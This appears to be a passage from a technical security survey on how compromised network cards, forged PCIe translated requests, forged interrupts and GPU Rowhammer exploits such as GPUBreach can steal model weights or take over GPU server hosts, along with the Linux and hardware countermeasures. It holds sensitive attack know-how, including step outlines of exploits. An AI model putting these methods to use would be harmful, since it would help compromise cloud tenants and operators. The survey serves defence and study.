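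5. When the driver withdraws the mapping, the kernel clears the page table entry and the IOTLB, and the IOMMU sends the card an invalidation request. The card deletes its cached copy and sends back an acknowledgement. The kernel can then safely use the page for something else.

The page table restricts the card only in step 2. Nothing in a translated write proves that the IOMMU supplied the address. A malicious card can skip the first three steps and send any physical address in step 4, or write to a page it is only allowed to read. It can also acknowledge an invalidation in step 5 but keep the translation, because the kernel cannot inspect the card's cache.

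IOMMUs check whether a device may use ATS. *IOMMU Support for Virtual-Address Remote DMA in an ARMv8 environment* (2025) describes AMD's check, which allows a translated request if one enable bit is set for the device. RISC-V International's *Data Structures*, part of an IOMMU specification for the open RISC-V processor architecture, defines a similar bit. Arm's *Chapter 5 Data structure formats* describes an optional setting that makes the SMMU check translated requests against the device's configuration entry.

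A device that passes such a check can still send any address. The checks also depend on the requester ID, so if ACS Source Validation is off, a card without permission to use ATS could send translated requests under the ID of a neighbour that has permission.

### A fake card that advertised ATS

Markettos and colleagues tested this weakness with their fake network card. At first the card did not advertise ATS, and it could not reach any memory. They then added ATS to the card's advertised features. Linux turned ATS on because it allowed any device that advertised the feature to use it. When the card marked its requests as translated, it could read and write all of memory.

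A Linux host in strict mode was therefore as exposed to this card as a host in passthrough mode, since the card was not using old translations. The attack should also leave no faults in the kernel log, because the IOMMU never looks up a mapping.

ACS has a setting that could have blocked the requests, but Linux did not turn it on by default. Markettos and colleagues suggest this may have been for performance.

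Only two of the nine test machines, a Dell laptop and the Xeon server, supported ATS. FreeBSD and macOS did not support it, and the researchers suspected that Windows did not either. The result therefore applied to fewer machines than their other attacks. It likely applies to GPU servers, though, since VMware's guide for them includes a step that enables ATS.

An attacker who compromises such a card's firmware would not have to fake ATS support, because the card already advertises it and Linux has enabled it. The attacker would still need to control the Address Type field, which some cards may set in fixed hardware. Nobody appears to have published this attack on a commercial network card, so an operator should ask the manufacturer whether firmware can set the field.

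### Why operators want it

With ATS, a virtual machine's network card gets the real address before it sends any data. If the administrator has turned on the ACS bit Direct Translated P2P, the switch can then send the translated request straight to a neighbouring GPU instead of through the root complex.

The Linux Plumbers Conference slides report the difference measured on a server with H100 GPUs and ConnectX-7 cards. The test program wrote data directly into GPU memory by RDMA.

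| Position of GPU and network card | Settings | Bare metal | Virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same switch | ACS on, no ATS | 85 Gb/s | 85 Gb/s |
| Same switch | ACS off, no ATS | 390 Gb/s | 85 Gb/s |
| Same switch | ATS on | 390 Gb/s | 390 Gb/s |
| Different switches, same CPU | ACS off | 255 Gb/s | 255 Gb/s |
| Different CPUs | ACS off | 250 Gb/s | 250 Gb/s |

ATS did not change the speed on bare metal, but in the virtual machine it made traffic under a common switch 4.6 times as fast, raising it from 85 Gb/s to 390 Gb/s. At the lower speed, 140 GB of weights would take about 13 seconds to arrive, compared with about 3 seconds at the higher speed. The difference would affect a training job more, because its GPUs exchange data continuously.

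Without ATS, transfers between a virtual machine's GPU and network card were three times as fast when the two devices were under different switches as when they shared one. Traffic between different switches passes through the root complex once instead of going up and down the same link. A provider that does not trust its network cards could pair devices this way and keep about two-thirds of full speed while the IOMMU checks every request.

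The figures are approximate and come from one engineer's slides. On a second server, turning ACS off on bare metal raised the speed only from 85 to 120 Gb/s, so the results depend on the machine. The slides compare Dell and Supermicro layouts but do not show which layout produced which figures.

ATS gives a compromised card more access than turning off ACS redirection does. With ATS and Direct Translated P2P on, the card can falsely mark its requests as translated and reach the host's DRAM as well as neighbouring GPUs. On a shared server, that DRAM includes the memory of other customers' virtual machines.

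### When the device's cache is too small

ATS also has performance limits. In Alibaba's experience, a network card's cache holds translations for tens of thousands of pages. If a translation isn't in the cache, the card has to request it from the IOMMU and wait for the reply.

Lu and colleagues measured the effect with a 200 Gb/s ConnectX-6 card, sending data from GPU memory over 16 connections in turn. They used 4 KB pages to create the worst case.

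| Size of each message | Throughput |
|---|---|
| Up to 2 MB | 190 Gb/s |
| Over 2 MB | 170 Gb/s |
| Over 32 MB | About 150 Gb/s |

At 2 MB each, the 16 buffers fill about 8,000 pages, and at 32 MB each they fill about 131,000, which is more than the card's cache can hold. The average delay of PCIe operations rose as throughput fell. The card's extra translation requests also caused more misses in the IOMMU's IOTLB.

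Larger pages should help here as they do with the IOTLB. If the card can store a 2 MiB translation as a single entry, 10,000 entries cover about 20 GB. Sharing the card among virtual devices makes the problem worse, because each one gets a smaller part of the cache.

Alibaba also reached a limit in the PCIe switches. Each container normally gets a virtual function, a virtual network card with its own requester ID. On one server model, each switch had room for only 32 IDs that use GPUDirect RDMA, which limited the whole server to 32 virtual functions, but Alibaba runs more than 100 containers on some servers.

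Alibaba's replacement system, Stellar, uses the company's own 400 Gb/s network card and avoids translation requests for GPU memory. Every RDMA card already has a table of the buffers that programs have registered. Alibaba extended each entry to record the buffer's final physical address and whether the buffer is in GPU or host memory. The card marks requests for GPU memory as translated, and the switch sends them directly to the GPU. It leaves requests for host memory unmarked, so the IOMMU translates them. Throughput stayed constant as the buffers grew.

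Stellar's normal operation confirms the weakness in step 4. The card marks requests as translated although it never queried the IOMMU for their addresses, and the PCIe switch accepts them.

In Stellar, host software intercepts each buffer registration, so a customer's container cannot write its own physical addresses directly into the table. But its virtual devices do not have separate requester IDs, so the IOMMU cannot use IDs to tell one container's traffic from another's, and the card itself has to keep the traffic separate.

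Because the card never needs to send a translated request to host memory, an operator could in principle block such requests at the root port and still let the switch below pass them between devices. This would restore the IOMMU's protection of host DRAM but leave GPU memory exposed to a compromised card. Lu and colleagues do not report blocking requests this way.

### What the countermeasures cover

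Several measures limit what a device can do with ATS. Some stop false translated requests, while others deal only with old translations in a device's cache.

| Measure | Does it stop false translated requests? | What it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing ATS to untrusted devices | Yes, since Linux 5.1 | Ordinary hosts, but only from devices on external ports |
| ACS Translation Blocking | Yes | Ordinary hosts; by default, only from devices on external ports |
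| Turning ATS off during a reset | Only during the reset | Any host that uses ATS, from stale translations |
| Quarantine after a missed acknowledgement (proposed) | Only after the device has failed to acknowledge an invalidation | Hosts with an Arm SMMU |
| Giving the device guest addresses (RISC-V) | Yes | The host and other virtual machines |
| Checking who owns the physical page | For protected pages, if the check covers device requests | Confidential virtual machines only |

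### Refusing ATS to untrusted devices

Linux developers needed two patches to refuse ATS to untrusted devices. Westerberg's patch to *iommu/vt-d* (2018), released in Linux 5.0, stopped the kernel from enabling ATS on them. But the Intel IOMMU driver still accepted translated requests from any device that advertised ATS, and a malicious device can send such requests even if the kernel hasn't enabled ATS. Baolu Lu's patch to *iommu/vt-d*, released in Linux 5.1, made the IOMMU reject these requests from untrusted devices.

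The two patches cover requests already marked as translated. They protect an ordinary host, but only from devices that Linux classes as untrusted. These normally don't include the network cards and GPUs inside a server.

Intel's developers also regarded the refusal as temporary. Shared virtual addressing depends on ATS, and *Prevent DMA attacks from untrusted devices* (Lu, 2019) listed restoring ATS securely for untrusted devices as remaining work.

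### Blocking translated requests at the port

ACS Translation Blocking stops translated requests at the port, before they reach the IOMMU or a neighbouring GPU, so it protects both host and GPU memory from forged ones. The port reports each blocked request as an error. Because the setting also blocks legitimate translated requests, it cannot be used with ATS on the same port.

Jain (2020), in *PCI/ACS*, made Linux block translated requests at external-facing ports and from untrusted devices, starting with version 5.10. Jain had also proposed blocking these requests from every device at boot and lifting the block only where Linux enabled ATS. That would have covered internal cards that do not use ATS, but it would not have stopped the Thunderclap card in an internal slot, because Linux would have lifted the block as soon as the card advertised ATS.

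Administrators can disable ATS for the whole machine with the kernel option pci=noats. In *PCI/ACS*, Williamson extended this option to turn on Translation Blocking as well, because an untrustworthy driver may control trustworthy hardware. This can happen on cloud servers when a provider assigns a device to a virtual machine.

On a bare-metal GPU server, this option closes the bypass with little loss of performance. In the conference tests, bare metal reached 390 Gb/s with or without ATS. Operators should first check that none of their software uses shared virtual addressing. They should also avoid the NCCL script from the previous section, because it turns Translation Blocking off again. If the script runs, the IOMMU should still reject translated requests to host memory, but the switch would no longer block those sent to a neighbouring GPU.

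The choice is harder for operators of virtual machines, who have the most to gain from ATS but also let customers run their own drivers on the devices. Turning ATS off would reduce direct traffic between devices under the same switch to 85 Gb/s in the tested configuration.

More recently, Santhanakrishnan (2025), in the patch *PCI*, suggested opening internal ports further by having Linux turn on Direct Translated P2P automatically for trusted internal devices when ATS is available. According to the patch, Linux in October 2025 still limited Translation Blocking to external ports, untrusted devices and machines with ATS turned off. The patch does not show whether the kernel's maintainers accepted the change.

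### Resets and missed acknowledgements

PCIe allows a device to ignore invalidation requests while it is resetting. The IOMMU then waits for an acknowledgement until the command times out, and the kernel cannot confirm that the device has deleted its old translations. Hypervisors routinely reset devices when assigning them to virtual machines, so this can happen without an attacker.

Chen proposed a fix in *Disable ATS via iommu during PCI resets* in June 2025. Before a reset, the kernel blocks the device's DMA, turns off ATS, waits for outstanding invalidations and stops sending new ones. It restores access afterwards. Chen posted an eighth version that December and by April 2026 was submitting eight corrections to the same functions, including one for further invalidation timeouts. Operators who rely on this protection should therefore check that their kernel has both the original patches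 and the corrections.

The method works only for resets that the kernel starts. Some PCIe ports can cut off a device by themselves after a serious error, and the kernel is notified only afterwards. A reset by the device's firmware or the sudden removal of a card may also happen without warning. In the discussion of Chen's first patches, Gunthorpe argued that if an invalidation fails, the IOMMU must cut off all of the device's access to that memory, most likely by disabling ATS and rejecting translated requests.

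According to Chen, in *iommu/arm-smmu-v3*, the Linux SMMU driver on Arm machines in March 2026 would carry on after a timeout, even though the device might still have translations for pages that the kernel had given to something else. Unlike in lazy mode, no 10 ms timer limits how long such a translation can last. Chen proposed identifying the unresponsive device and turning off its ATS until it was successfully reset.

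Developer Kevin Tian wanted the change added to older kernels as a security fix, but Gunthorpe saw it as a new reliability feature, while accepting that the existing driver continued with "compromised security assumptions". The proposal depended on other patches not yet accepted into Linux, and it handled only devices that are alone in their IOMMU group.

These patches protect ordinary hosts as well as virtual machines, but mainly from slow, broken or resetting devices. A malicious card can acknowledge every invalidation on time while keeping the old translations, and so never trigger the quarantine. It could also send a made-up physical address.

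### Checks on the physical address

A translated request must still pass any check made on the physical address after translation. RISC-V International's *Memory-mapped register interface* describes a similar option, in which the IOMMU gives the device a guest address instead of a physical one. The IOMMU still has to translate this address before the request can reach DRAM, so a false one should lead only to the guest's own memory. But a switch cannot use a guest address to find a neighbouring GPU, so the traffic would have to go through the root complex again, losing much of the speed that operators want from ATS.

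AMD and Arm hardware checks who owns each physical page, to protect confidential virtual machines from the rest of the server. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes the two main protections in AMD's technology, SEV-SNP. The memory controller encrypts each virtual machine's memory with a separate key, and the reverse map table records which pages belong to which virtual machine, so that the hardware can detect tampering. SEV-SNP treats both PCIe devices and the hypervisor as untrusted.

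Encryption should prevent a network card from reading weights in a confidential machine's private memory, whatever the card puts in the Address Type field, because the card would receive encrypted data at best. Preventing false writes requires a check against the reverse map table. The CPU's cores make this check for their own accesses, but a device's requests do not pass through the cores, so the IOMMU has to check them. An operator should confirm with AMD that the IOMMU does so for translated requests on the processor in question.

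Arm's equivalent is the granule protection check. A table assigns each block of physical memory to one of four worlds, including the normal world of the host and the realm world of confidential virtual machines. The SMMU checks this table after translation. A reply to Jaehyuk's *question about smmu* on Arm's developer forum says that any device access to a realm page causes a fault, and that later versions would let chosen devices access realm pages. Arm's *Learn the architecture* added a description of this extension, called device assignment, in September 2025. The check depends on the physical address, so a device should not be able to avoid it by marking a request as translated.

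Neither AMD's nor Arm's check protects an ordinary host, including one that runs models directly on the hardware, from false translated requests by its own network card. The kernel, page cache and pinned buffers all belong to the host, and the ownership tables do not separate memory meant for the card from the rest. Even in a confidential virtual machine, the checks cover only the server's DRAM. A translated request that a switch sends straight to a GPU bypasses them, so the GPU has to protect the weights in its own memory.

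## Forged interrupts and the 2011 attack on Intel VT-d

A PCIe device interrupts the CPU by writing to a special memory address. A device that can choose where it writes can choose which interrupt the CPU receives, and address translation does not stop it. In *Following the White Rabbit*, Wojtczuk and Rutkowska (2011) used this to take over the Xen hypervisor from inside a virtual machine, even though VT-d confined the virtual machine's network card to the memory it was allowed to use. Interrupt remapping, a separate IOMMU function, defends against this attack by checking which interrupts each device may raise.

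### How a write becomes an interrupt

Older computers had dedicated wires for interrupts. A PCIe device instead sends a message-signalled interrupt (MSI), which is an ordinary four-byte memory write to a reserved address range. On Intel and AMD machines, this range is 1 MiB long, sits a little below 4 GiB, and contains the addresses that start with FEE in hexadecimal. An interrupt controller inside the CPU recognizes the address and interrupts a core, and the write never reaches DRAM.

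The address selects the core. The four bytes of data contain a vector, which is the number of the handler the core should run, and a delivery mode, which specifies the kind of interrupt. The kernel normally chooses both and stores them in the device's configuration registers, and the device sends them to signal an event, such as the arrival of a packet.

A hypervisor can stop a virtual machine from changing those registers, and Xen did so by default. But Wojtczuk and Rutkowska found that many devices can produce the same message with a normal DMA write. A driver tells a network card where to write incoming data, so an attacker who controls the driver can give the card an address in the interrupt range. The attacker needs no special card or altered firmware, and the researchers demonstrated the method with a common Intel network controller.

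VT-d does not translate writes to this range, and a hypervisor cannot block them without also blocking every legitimate MSI, which uses the same range. In the comments on *Following the White Rabbit* (2011), the blog post that announced the paper, Rutkowska said that sending interrupts in the same form as data was a design mistake and suggested that PCIe should have had a separate packet type for interrupts.

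In 2010, Xen's developers discussed whether to give virtual machines full access to their devices' configuration registers, and generally concluded that it was safe because VT-d would contain any damage. Ian Pratt, Xen's chief architect, worried that some devices might trigger system management interrupts, which make the CPU run firmware code, but nobody pointed out the danger of MSIs.

### From a virtual machine to the hypervisor

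The attacker in the 2011 paper controls a virtual machine with its own device. On a GPU server, the attacker could be a cloud tenant or someone who has broken into a tenant's machine. The researchers used 64-bit Xen 4.0.1 on Intel hardware without interrupt remapping. Every Intel desktop and laptop platform before the Sandy Bridge processors of early 2011 lacked this feature, though some Xeon servers had supported it for at least two years by then.

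They identified three classes of attack. In each, the CPU treats a device's message as if it were something that only software or the CPU itself should produce.

| Forged event | Intended effect | What stood in the way on Xen |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up signal, which normally wakes a core during boot | A core restarts and runs the attacker's code outside any virtual machine | The code has to be in the first 1 MB of memory, which Xen never gave to guests; a core running a hypervisor delays the signal until shutdown |
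| Call to the hypervisor | Xen carries out a request as if the privileged virtual machine had made it | The core's registers must hold suitable values at that instant, and a failed attempt blocks further ones on that core |
| CPU exception | The handler misreads the saved state and returns to the attacker's code with full privileges | Xen's handler halted the machine instead of returning |

Intel's manuals did not list the start-up signal among the interrupts that a device can send, but the hardware accepted it. Wojtczuk and Rutkowska considered this an implementation bug. They blamed the other two classes on early x86 design, which used the same set of numbers for device interrupts, system calls and exceptions.

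All three looked impractical at first, so the researchers spent more time on the forged call. They found that it could interrupt Xen while Xen was handling a genuine call from the attacker's virtual machine. The forged call left behind a wrong value, which made Xen overwrite part of its own memory and then run the attacker's code.

The exploit depended heavily on the target. It worked with Xen as compiled on Fedora 13, but Fedora 14's default compiler settings produced code without the weakness. Xen's memory layout also varied between chipsets. On one test system with Intel's Q45 chipset, the researchers expected a very high success rate, and Xen could continue running normally after the attack. A tenant who takes over a hypervisor this way can read the memory of every virtual machine on the server, including another customer's model weights, unless the hardware encrypts that memory.

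### What software could and could not fix

That May, Xen's developers warned in the advisory *VT-d (PCI passthrough) MSI trap injection* (2011) that any host using VT-d to give devices to untrusted virtual machines was vulnerable if it lacked interrupt remapping, whether it ran Xen, KVM (Linux's built-in hypervisor) or another hypervisor. The attack added no new risk for hosts that assigned devices without an IOMMU, because their guests could already escape through ordinary DMA.

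A patch made Xen check whether an apparent call had actually been sent by a device, and blocked the forged exception. According to the advisory, a guest could still crash the whole machine. Beulich (2011), a Xen developer, objected to a claim that the patch stopped all known exploits, because it did not cover the start-up signal or two other kinds of high-priority interrupt. Deegan (2011), another Xen developer, wrote that the only real fix was for the hardware to remap interrupts and the hypervisor to enforce that remapping.

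### A table of permitted interrupts

With interrupt remapping on, a device's interrupt message contains an index into a table that the kernel or hypervisor controls, instead of a vector and delivery mode. The IOMMU looks up the entry, checks that the sender is allowed to use it, and delivers the interrupt described there. If the message doesn't match a valid entry, the IOMMU discards it.

On Intel machines, each entry records the requester ID of the device that may use it. AMD keeps a separate table for each device, as Gunthorpe explains in *Merge branch 'isolated_msi' into iommufd.git for-next*, a summary of changes to the Linux kernel. On Arm servers with version 3 of Arm's interrupt controller, that controller makes the check instead of the SMMU. It receives a device ID with each message and looks up which interrupts that device may trigger.

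The check has the same weakness as address translation, because a malicious card may be able to send another device's requester ID. But Wojtczuk and Rutkowska point out that this would help an attacker little in their attacks. No device has a legitimate reason to send a start-up signal, a hypervisor call or a CPU exception, so a correctly filled table contains no entry for any of them. At worst, the card could raise the other device's ordinary interrupts.

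The older message format, in which the device specifies the vector itself, remains a problem. For compatibility, Intel's hardware can accept these messages even with remapping on, and it delivers them without consulting the table. It accepts them only if software has enabled the older format and the CPU's interrupt controllers are not in x2APIC mode, a newer mode for large systems. Because x2APIC mode blocks the older format, Wojtczuk and Rutkowska recommend always using that mode on machines with remapping.

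Remapping can also be missing without an administrator noticing. On a Sandy Bridge machine that supported it, the researchers altered the tables that describe the hardware to the operating system before Xen started. Xen booted without remapping, even though its settings required the IOMMU and the machine used TXT, Intel's measured launch. An attacker would need control of the boot disk or a similar way to interfere with startup. A second patch in Xen's advisory made Xen refuse to boot if an administrator required the IOMMU and remapping was unavailable.

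### What VFIO refuses, and what the override gives up

VFIO makes a similar check before it assigns a device to a virtual machine. The kernel patch series *irq* (Gunthorpe, 2022) calls the required property "isolated MSI", which means that hardware between the device and the CPU must block any interrupt that the kernel has not assigned to that device. If any device in an IOMMU group lacks this protection, VFIO does not assign the group.

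Before these patches, part of the check applied to the whole machine. The new version follows the path from each device to the CPU, because protection can differ within one machine. Linux already had an exception for one Arm platform, Socionext's SynQuacer, where an extra component in front of the interrupt controller breaks the isolation. Torvalds merged the new check into the main kernel, where it also applies to IOMMUFD, a newer interface for the same purpose.

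An administrator can override the refusal with the allow_unsafe_interrupts option. VFIO's error message names the option, so someone trying to get a GPU working in a virtual machine may turn it on without knowing what it does. The IOMMU still confines the GPU's DMA to the virtual machine's memory, but the tenant can send interrupts to the host's drivers, the hypervisor and other virtual machines, as in the 2011 attack.

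Williamson, who maintains VFIO, recalled the danger of forged interrupts as mostly denial of service. That understates the 2011 result, since Wojtczuk and Rutkowska ran their own code in the hypervisor. Their exploit was specific to Xen, however, so it does not establish that a tenant could do the same on a current KVM host. Williamson also said that a well-behaved device is extremely unlikely to write to the interrupt range by accident, which is a good reason for a hobbyist with one trusted virtual machine not to worry. A cloud provider has little reason to go without interrupt remapping, because server hardware has supported it for more than fifteen years.

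### Passthrough mode and an IOMMU that is off

Interrupt remapping can stay on when a host is in passthrough mode. Linux manages it separately from address translation, and Gunthorpe writes that the kernel's address translation domains do not affect the security of MSIs. A host can therefore let its own network card access all of memory while still checking the interrupts from a tenant's GPU.

| Host configuration | Memory that the host's own devices can reach | Forged interrupts from a tenant's device |
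|---|---|---|
| Lazy or strict mode, remapping on | Mapped pages, plus stale ones in lazy mode | Blocked |
| Passthrough mode, remapping on | All | Blocked |
| Translation on, remapping missing | Mapped pages, plus stale ones in lazy mode | Possible if the administrator overrides VFIO's refusal |
| IOMMU off in firmware | All | The host cannot safely assign devices at all |

Interrupt remapping does little to protect a host in passthrough mode from its own devices, because a compromised network card can overwrite the kernel directly without forging an interrupt. It matters most for devices in virtual machines and for hosts in lazy or strict mode, where a malicious card could otherwise use interrupts to bypass the translation tables.

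Switching off the IOMMU in firmware for speed also disables interrupt remapping on Intel and AMD machines. On Arm, this protection should remain because it is part of the interrupt controller.

Large servers have a practical reason to keep remapping on. The older message format has only eight bits for the target core, too few for a machine with two 96-core processors and 384 hardware threads. Remapping table entries can hold larger core numbers. Remapping is therefore probably on in big GPU servers, but a particular manufacturer may ship them with it off. An operator should check the boot log for both remapping and x2APIC mode, and confirm that nobody has turned on VFIO's override.

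Linux turns on interrupt remapping while it sets up the CPU's interrupt controllers, before drivers start requesting interrupts. Firmware that blocks DMA earlier in the boot may not check interrupts, because VT-d enables the two functions separately.

### An attack with remapping on

Three years after the Xen exploit, Pék, Lanzi and colleagues tried a range of published attacks against Xen 4.2 and KVM 3.5 in *On the Feasibility of Software Attacks on Commodity Virtual Machine Monitors* (2014). Their machine had an Intel Core i5-2500 processor, and the attacking virtual machine controlled an Intel network card. Most of the older attacks no longer reached beyond the attacker's own virtual machine. At the time, KVM by default used passthrough for the host's devices, along with remapping and x2APIC mode.

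The researchers then wrote a program to send many variations of interrupt messages and watched how the host reacted. Even with every protection on, the chipset correctly blocked certain malformed messages but also reported a serious hardware error to the CPU. That report arrives as a non-maskable interrupt (NMI), which a core cannot postpone. The remapping hardware does not check the NMI because it comes from the chipset and so does not carry the requester ID of the virtual machine's device.

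The effect depended on the host's settings. The host might report a false hardware fault, which could lead an administrator to replace a working motherboard, or it might halt, stopping every virtual machine on it. Pék and colleagues reproduced the halt. They judged that it would be difficult to use the NMI to run code in the hypervisor, as in 2011, because an NMI handler does not change the saved register values that the earlier exploit corrupted.

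The flaw, CVE-2013-3495, affected Intel platforms that report system errors this way, as servers typically do. Xen's developers and Intel found no ideal fix. An operator could turn off error reports from the memory controller hub, but would then miss real faults. Software could instead suppress just the reports that malformed interrupts cause, but developers would have to update it for each new chipset. For a GPU cloud, the demonstrated risk is that one tenant can interrupt everyone else's training jobs, rather than read their weights.

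Pék and colleagues also describe a flaw in the sender check, CVE-2013-1952. Interrupts from PCI bridges did not carry enough information for the remapping table to verify their source, so a virtual machine that controlled a bridge could inject arbitrary interrupts. A provider can prevent this attack by never assigning bridges to tenants.

Another finding is that firmware can list an IOMMU that the chipset does not support. One test computer had a chipset without IOMMU support, and KVM correctly refused to assign its network card. After a firmware update, KVM allowed the assignment because the new firmware listed an IOMMU, although the chipset had not changed. A kernel also learns about interrupt remapping from firmware tables, so a provider that buys a new server model should test whether the hardware actually rejects interrupts that a device is not allowed to send.

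## A GPU turned against its host by Rowhammer (GPUBreach, 2026)

A DMA attack can also start from an ordinary GPU program, without a malicious card, altered firmware or administrator rights. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that flips bits in a GPU's memory until it controls the GPU's page tables. The program then uses the GPU's DMA to gain root (full administrator) access to the host. The exploit works even with the IOMMU on, because NVIDIA's driver trusts data in host memory that the GPU is allowed to write.

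### Flipping bits by reading memory

DRAM stores each bit as a charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. Reading data activates the whole row that contains it, which drains a little charge from the rows on either side. If a program activates a row often enough before the next refresh restores that charge, some bits in the neighbouring rows change value, an effect called Rowhammer. Page permissions don't prevent this because the program never accesses the damaged row.

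Researchers first described Rowhammer in CPU memory in 2014. *GPUHammer* (2025) extended it to an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation GPU with 48 GB of GDDR6 memory that cloud providers also rent out. A GPU is a harder target because each memory access takes almost four times as long as on a CPU, and the memory refreshes its rows at least every 32 ms. GPUHammer had to use many threads at once to activate rows quickly enough between refreshes. It corrupted the weights of another program's model, which lowered the model's accuracy, but it could not read the weights.

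### From one flipped bit to all of GPU memory

A GPU has its own page tables, which translate the addresses that programs use and keep programs out of each other's memory. NVIDIA GPUs store these tables in the same memory as the programs' data. An ordinary program cannot write to them, but Rowhammer can change them. In outline, GPUBreach works as follows:

1. The attacker searches the card for weak cells. Lin, Yan and colleagues spent about 21 hours on six memory banks (a bank is a section of DRAM that opens one row at a time). They found 34 bits that flipped, nine of them in useful positions.
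2. The program gets the GPU driver to place one of the program's own page tables on a vulnerable row. The driver normally keeps page tables away from user data, but it takes space from the common pool when the first area is full.
3. The program hammers the neighbouring rows. A flipped bit makes a page table entry point to a different page. This step succeeded in 44% of 50 attempts, so the program usually has to repeat it.
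4. The program arranges for another of its page tables to occupy the page that the altered entry now points to. It can then edit that table like ordinary data and give itself access to any address in GPU memory.

After the search, the whole process took 17 seconds on average. It can run while other programs use the GPU, whether they take turns or run at the same time through NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service.

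### Reading out a language model

GPUBreach used this access to copy the weights of a language model that another process was running on the same GPU. The tested models came from the Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma families, and each had about 16 GB of parameters. A complete copy took about 1.5 minutes, which is roughly 180 MB/s if it covered only the model and 530 MB/s if it covered the whole card. These rates are within the range of the FPGA cards that work with PCILeech, but this attack requires only permission to run a program.

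Lin, Yan and colleagues calculated simple statistics for each layer, such as the mean and the share of zeros, and compared them with those of public models. This identified the family of every model they tested, including fine-tuned versions, but they did not run a stolen model. They report similarity scores above 0.99 within each family, although their table includes a 0.97 for one Gemma model. The Mistral models scored 0.94 against Llama 2, so the margin was sometimes small. The experiment is good evidence that an attacker can read weights from GPU memory, but weaker evidence that an attacker could reassemble a private model whose layout they don't know.

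A secret can leak even if it is in GPU memory only briefly. A private encryption key that stayed there for about 0.6 ms leaked in 44 of 1,000 key exchanges.

Write access lets the attacker sabotage models without changing their weights, so an operator who checks only the weights would find nothing wrong. GPUBreach changed a single branch instruction in cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix arithmetic. This reduced the accuracy of five image classifiers from 57–80% to about 0.1% and changed their running time by less than 7%.

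### Reaching host memory with the IOMMU off

A GPU page table entry can also point to host memory, since GPUs regularly fetch data from it. A program that controls its own page tables can therefore direct the GPU's DMA to host addresses it chooses.

Two other attacks published in 2026, GDDRHammer and GeForge, use this route. According to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026), a blog post that quotes press coverage of both, GDDRHammer corrupts the last level of the GPU's page tables, while GeForge corrupts the directory that points to that level. Each attack gains access to the GPU's memory and then to all of the host's. Andrew Kwong, a co-author of GDDRHammer, calls the outcome "complete compromise of the machine". GeForge's demonstration ended with a root shell on a computer with an RTX 3060, a consumer card.

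Both attacks need the IOMMU to be off. Tom's Hardware's *New GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks can fully infiltrate your system* wrongly treats this as the harder case, reporting that GeForge works "even when" the IOMMU is disabled. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a later attack from the same university as GPUBreach, confirms that both teams had the IOMMU disabled. The blog post calls this the default BIOS setting, but defaults vary between servers, as the section on translation costs explains.

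| Attack | Bit flips per bank on an RTX A6000 | What it corrupts | Result on the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 2.0 | Model weights | None shown |
| GDDRHammer | 94.8 | GPU page table | Access to all memory, IOMMU off |
| GeForge | 2.2 | GPU page directory | Access to all memory, IOMMU off |
| GPUBreach | 5.6 | GPU page table | Root, IOMMU on |
| GPUThor | 14,311 | GPU page table | Root, ECC on; the IOMMU was also on in one case |

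Lin, Qu and colleagues compiled the flip counts, all for GPUs with error correction (ECC) off. GeForge also produced 1,171 flips on the RTX 3060, compared with 202 on the A6000, according to Schneier on Security.

In passthrough mode, a host should be as exposed to GDDRHammer and GeForge as it would be with no IOMMU. Lazy or strict mode should stop both attacks as published, because the forged entries would point to pages that the driver has not mapped for the GPU. These modes would not necessarily protect weights in another program's pinned buffer, because the IOMMU identifies the GPU and not the program running on it.

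### Root access with the IOMMU on

Lin, Yan and colleagues tested GPUBreach on an AMD workstation running Ubuntu 22.04. With the IOMMU on, the compromised GPU could reach only the host memory that the driver had mapped for it. Part of that memory held messages to the driver from the GPU's management processor and memory management unit. GPU programs normally cannot write there, but the IOMMU cannot distinguish requests from different parts of the GPU.

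The driver treated these messages as coming from trustworthy hardware. In dozens of places, it used numbers from the GPU as copy sizes, loop limits or list indexes without checking them. Some checks existed only in debug builds.

The attacking program overwrote a message before the driver read it. The driver then copied more data than its private buffer could hold and overwrote its own internal data. Some of that data controlled where the driver would write next, so the program could change kernel memory that the GPU could not reach, and it used this to give itself root access. The GPU needed a reset afterwards, but the host kept running.

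Every DMA request in this attack went to a page the GPU was allowed to write. Strict mode would not have helped, since the driver keeps these buffers mapped while it uses the GPU. Bounce buffers would not have helped either, because the driver would have copied the false message along with the genuine ones. The earlier Thunderclap attack also targeted the host through permitted memory, but it needed a custom card.

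The exploit also needs the addresses of certain kernel data. GPUBreach assumes an attacker can get them through a separate side channel, so the attack depends on another weakness in the host. The buffers were easier to find because they kept the same IOVAs after every restart.

When a virtual machine has its own GPU, NVIDIA's driver runs inside the guest, so the same exploit should give control of the guest but not the hypervisor. The risk is greater when containers from different customers share a GPU and a host kernel, because root access to that kernel exposes all of them. An operator who runs untrusted code in a container with GPU access faces a similar risk even if only one customer uses the GPU.

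### Error correction raises the difficulty

GPUHammer, GDDRHammer, GeForge and GPUBreach all needed ECC to be off. On the A6000, ECC adds check bits to every 16 bytes of data, which let the GPU correct one wrong bit and detect two. It takes up 6.25% of the memory and can slow the GPU by up to 10%, so some owners leave it off. Lin, Yan and colleagues found two cloud providers renting out A6000 and A4000 GPUs with ECC off by default.

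GPUThor, published in August 2026, showed that turning on ECC does not always stop Rowhammer attacks. GDDR6 memory has a built-in defence that detects frequently activated rows and refreshes their neighbours. Earlier attacks spent most of their activations on decoy rows so that the defence would detect those instead. GPUThor activates the rows next to its target much more often than the decoys, which produces far more bit flips. Its headline figure of up to 500 times as many flips as GDDRHammer compares an A5000 with an A6000. On the A6000 alone, the increase is about 151 times, which is still enough for several flips to occur in the same 16 bytes.

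Lin, Qu and colleagues could test GPUThor with ECC enabled only on the A6000, because their cloud provider did not let them turn it on for the other cards. In four banks, they produced 94 double-bit errors that ECC detected but could not correct. They also produced one triple-bit error, which ECC treated as a single-bit error and changed to another wrong value.

After a double-bit error, the GPU takes about 10 ms to stop all programs. The exploit can change host memory in less than 1 ms, and 26 of the 94 errors were in suitable positions. This version needs the IOMMU off, because GPUBreach's attack on the driver is hard to complete in 10 ms. The triple-bit error did not stop the program, so the researchers could run GPUBreach's full exploit and become root with both ECC and the IOMMU on.

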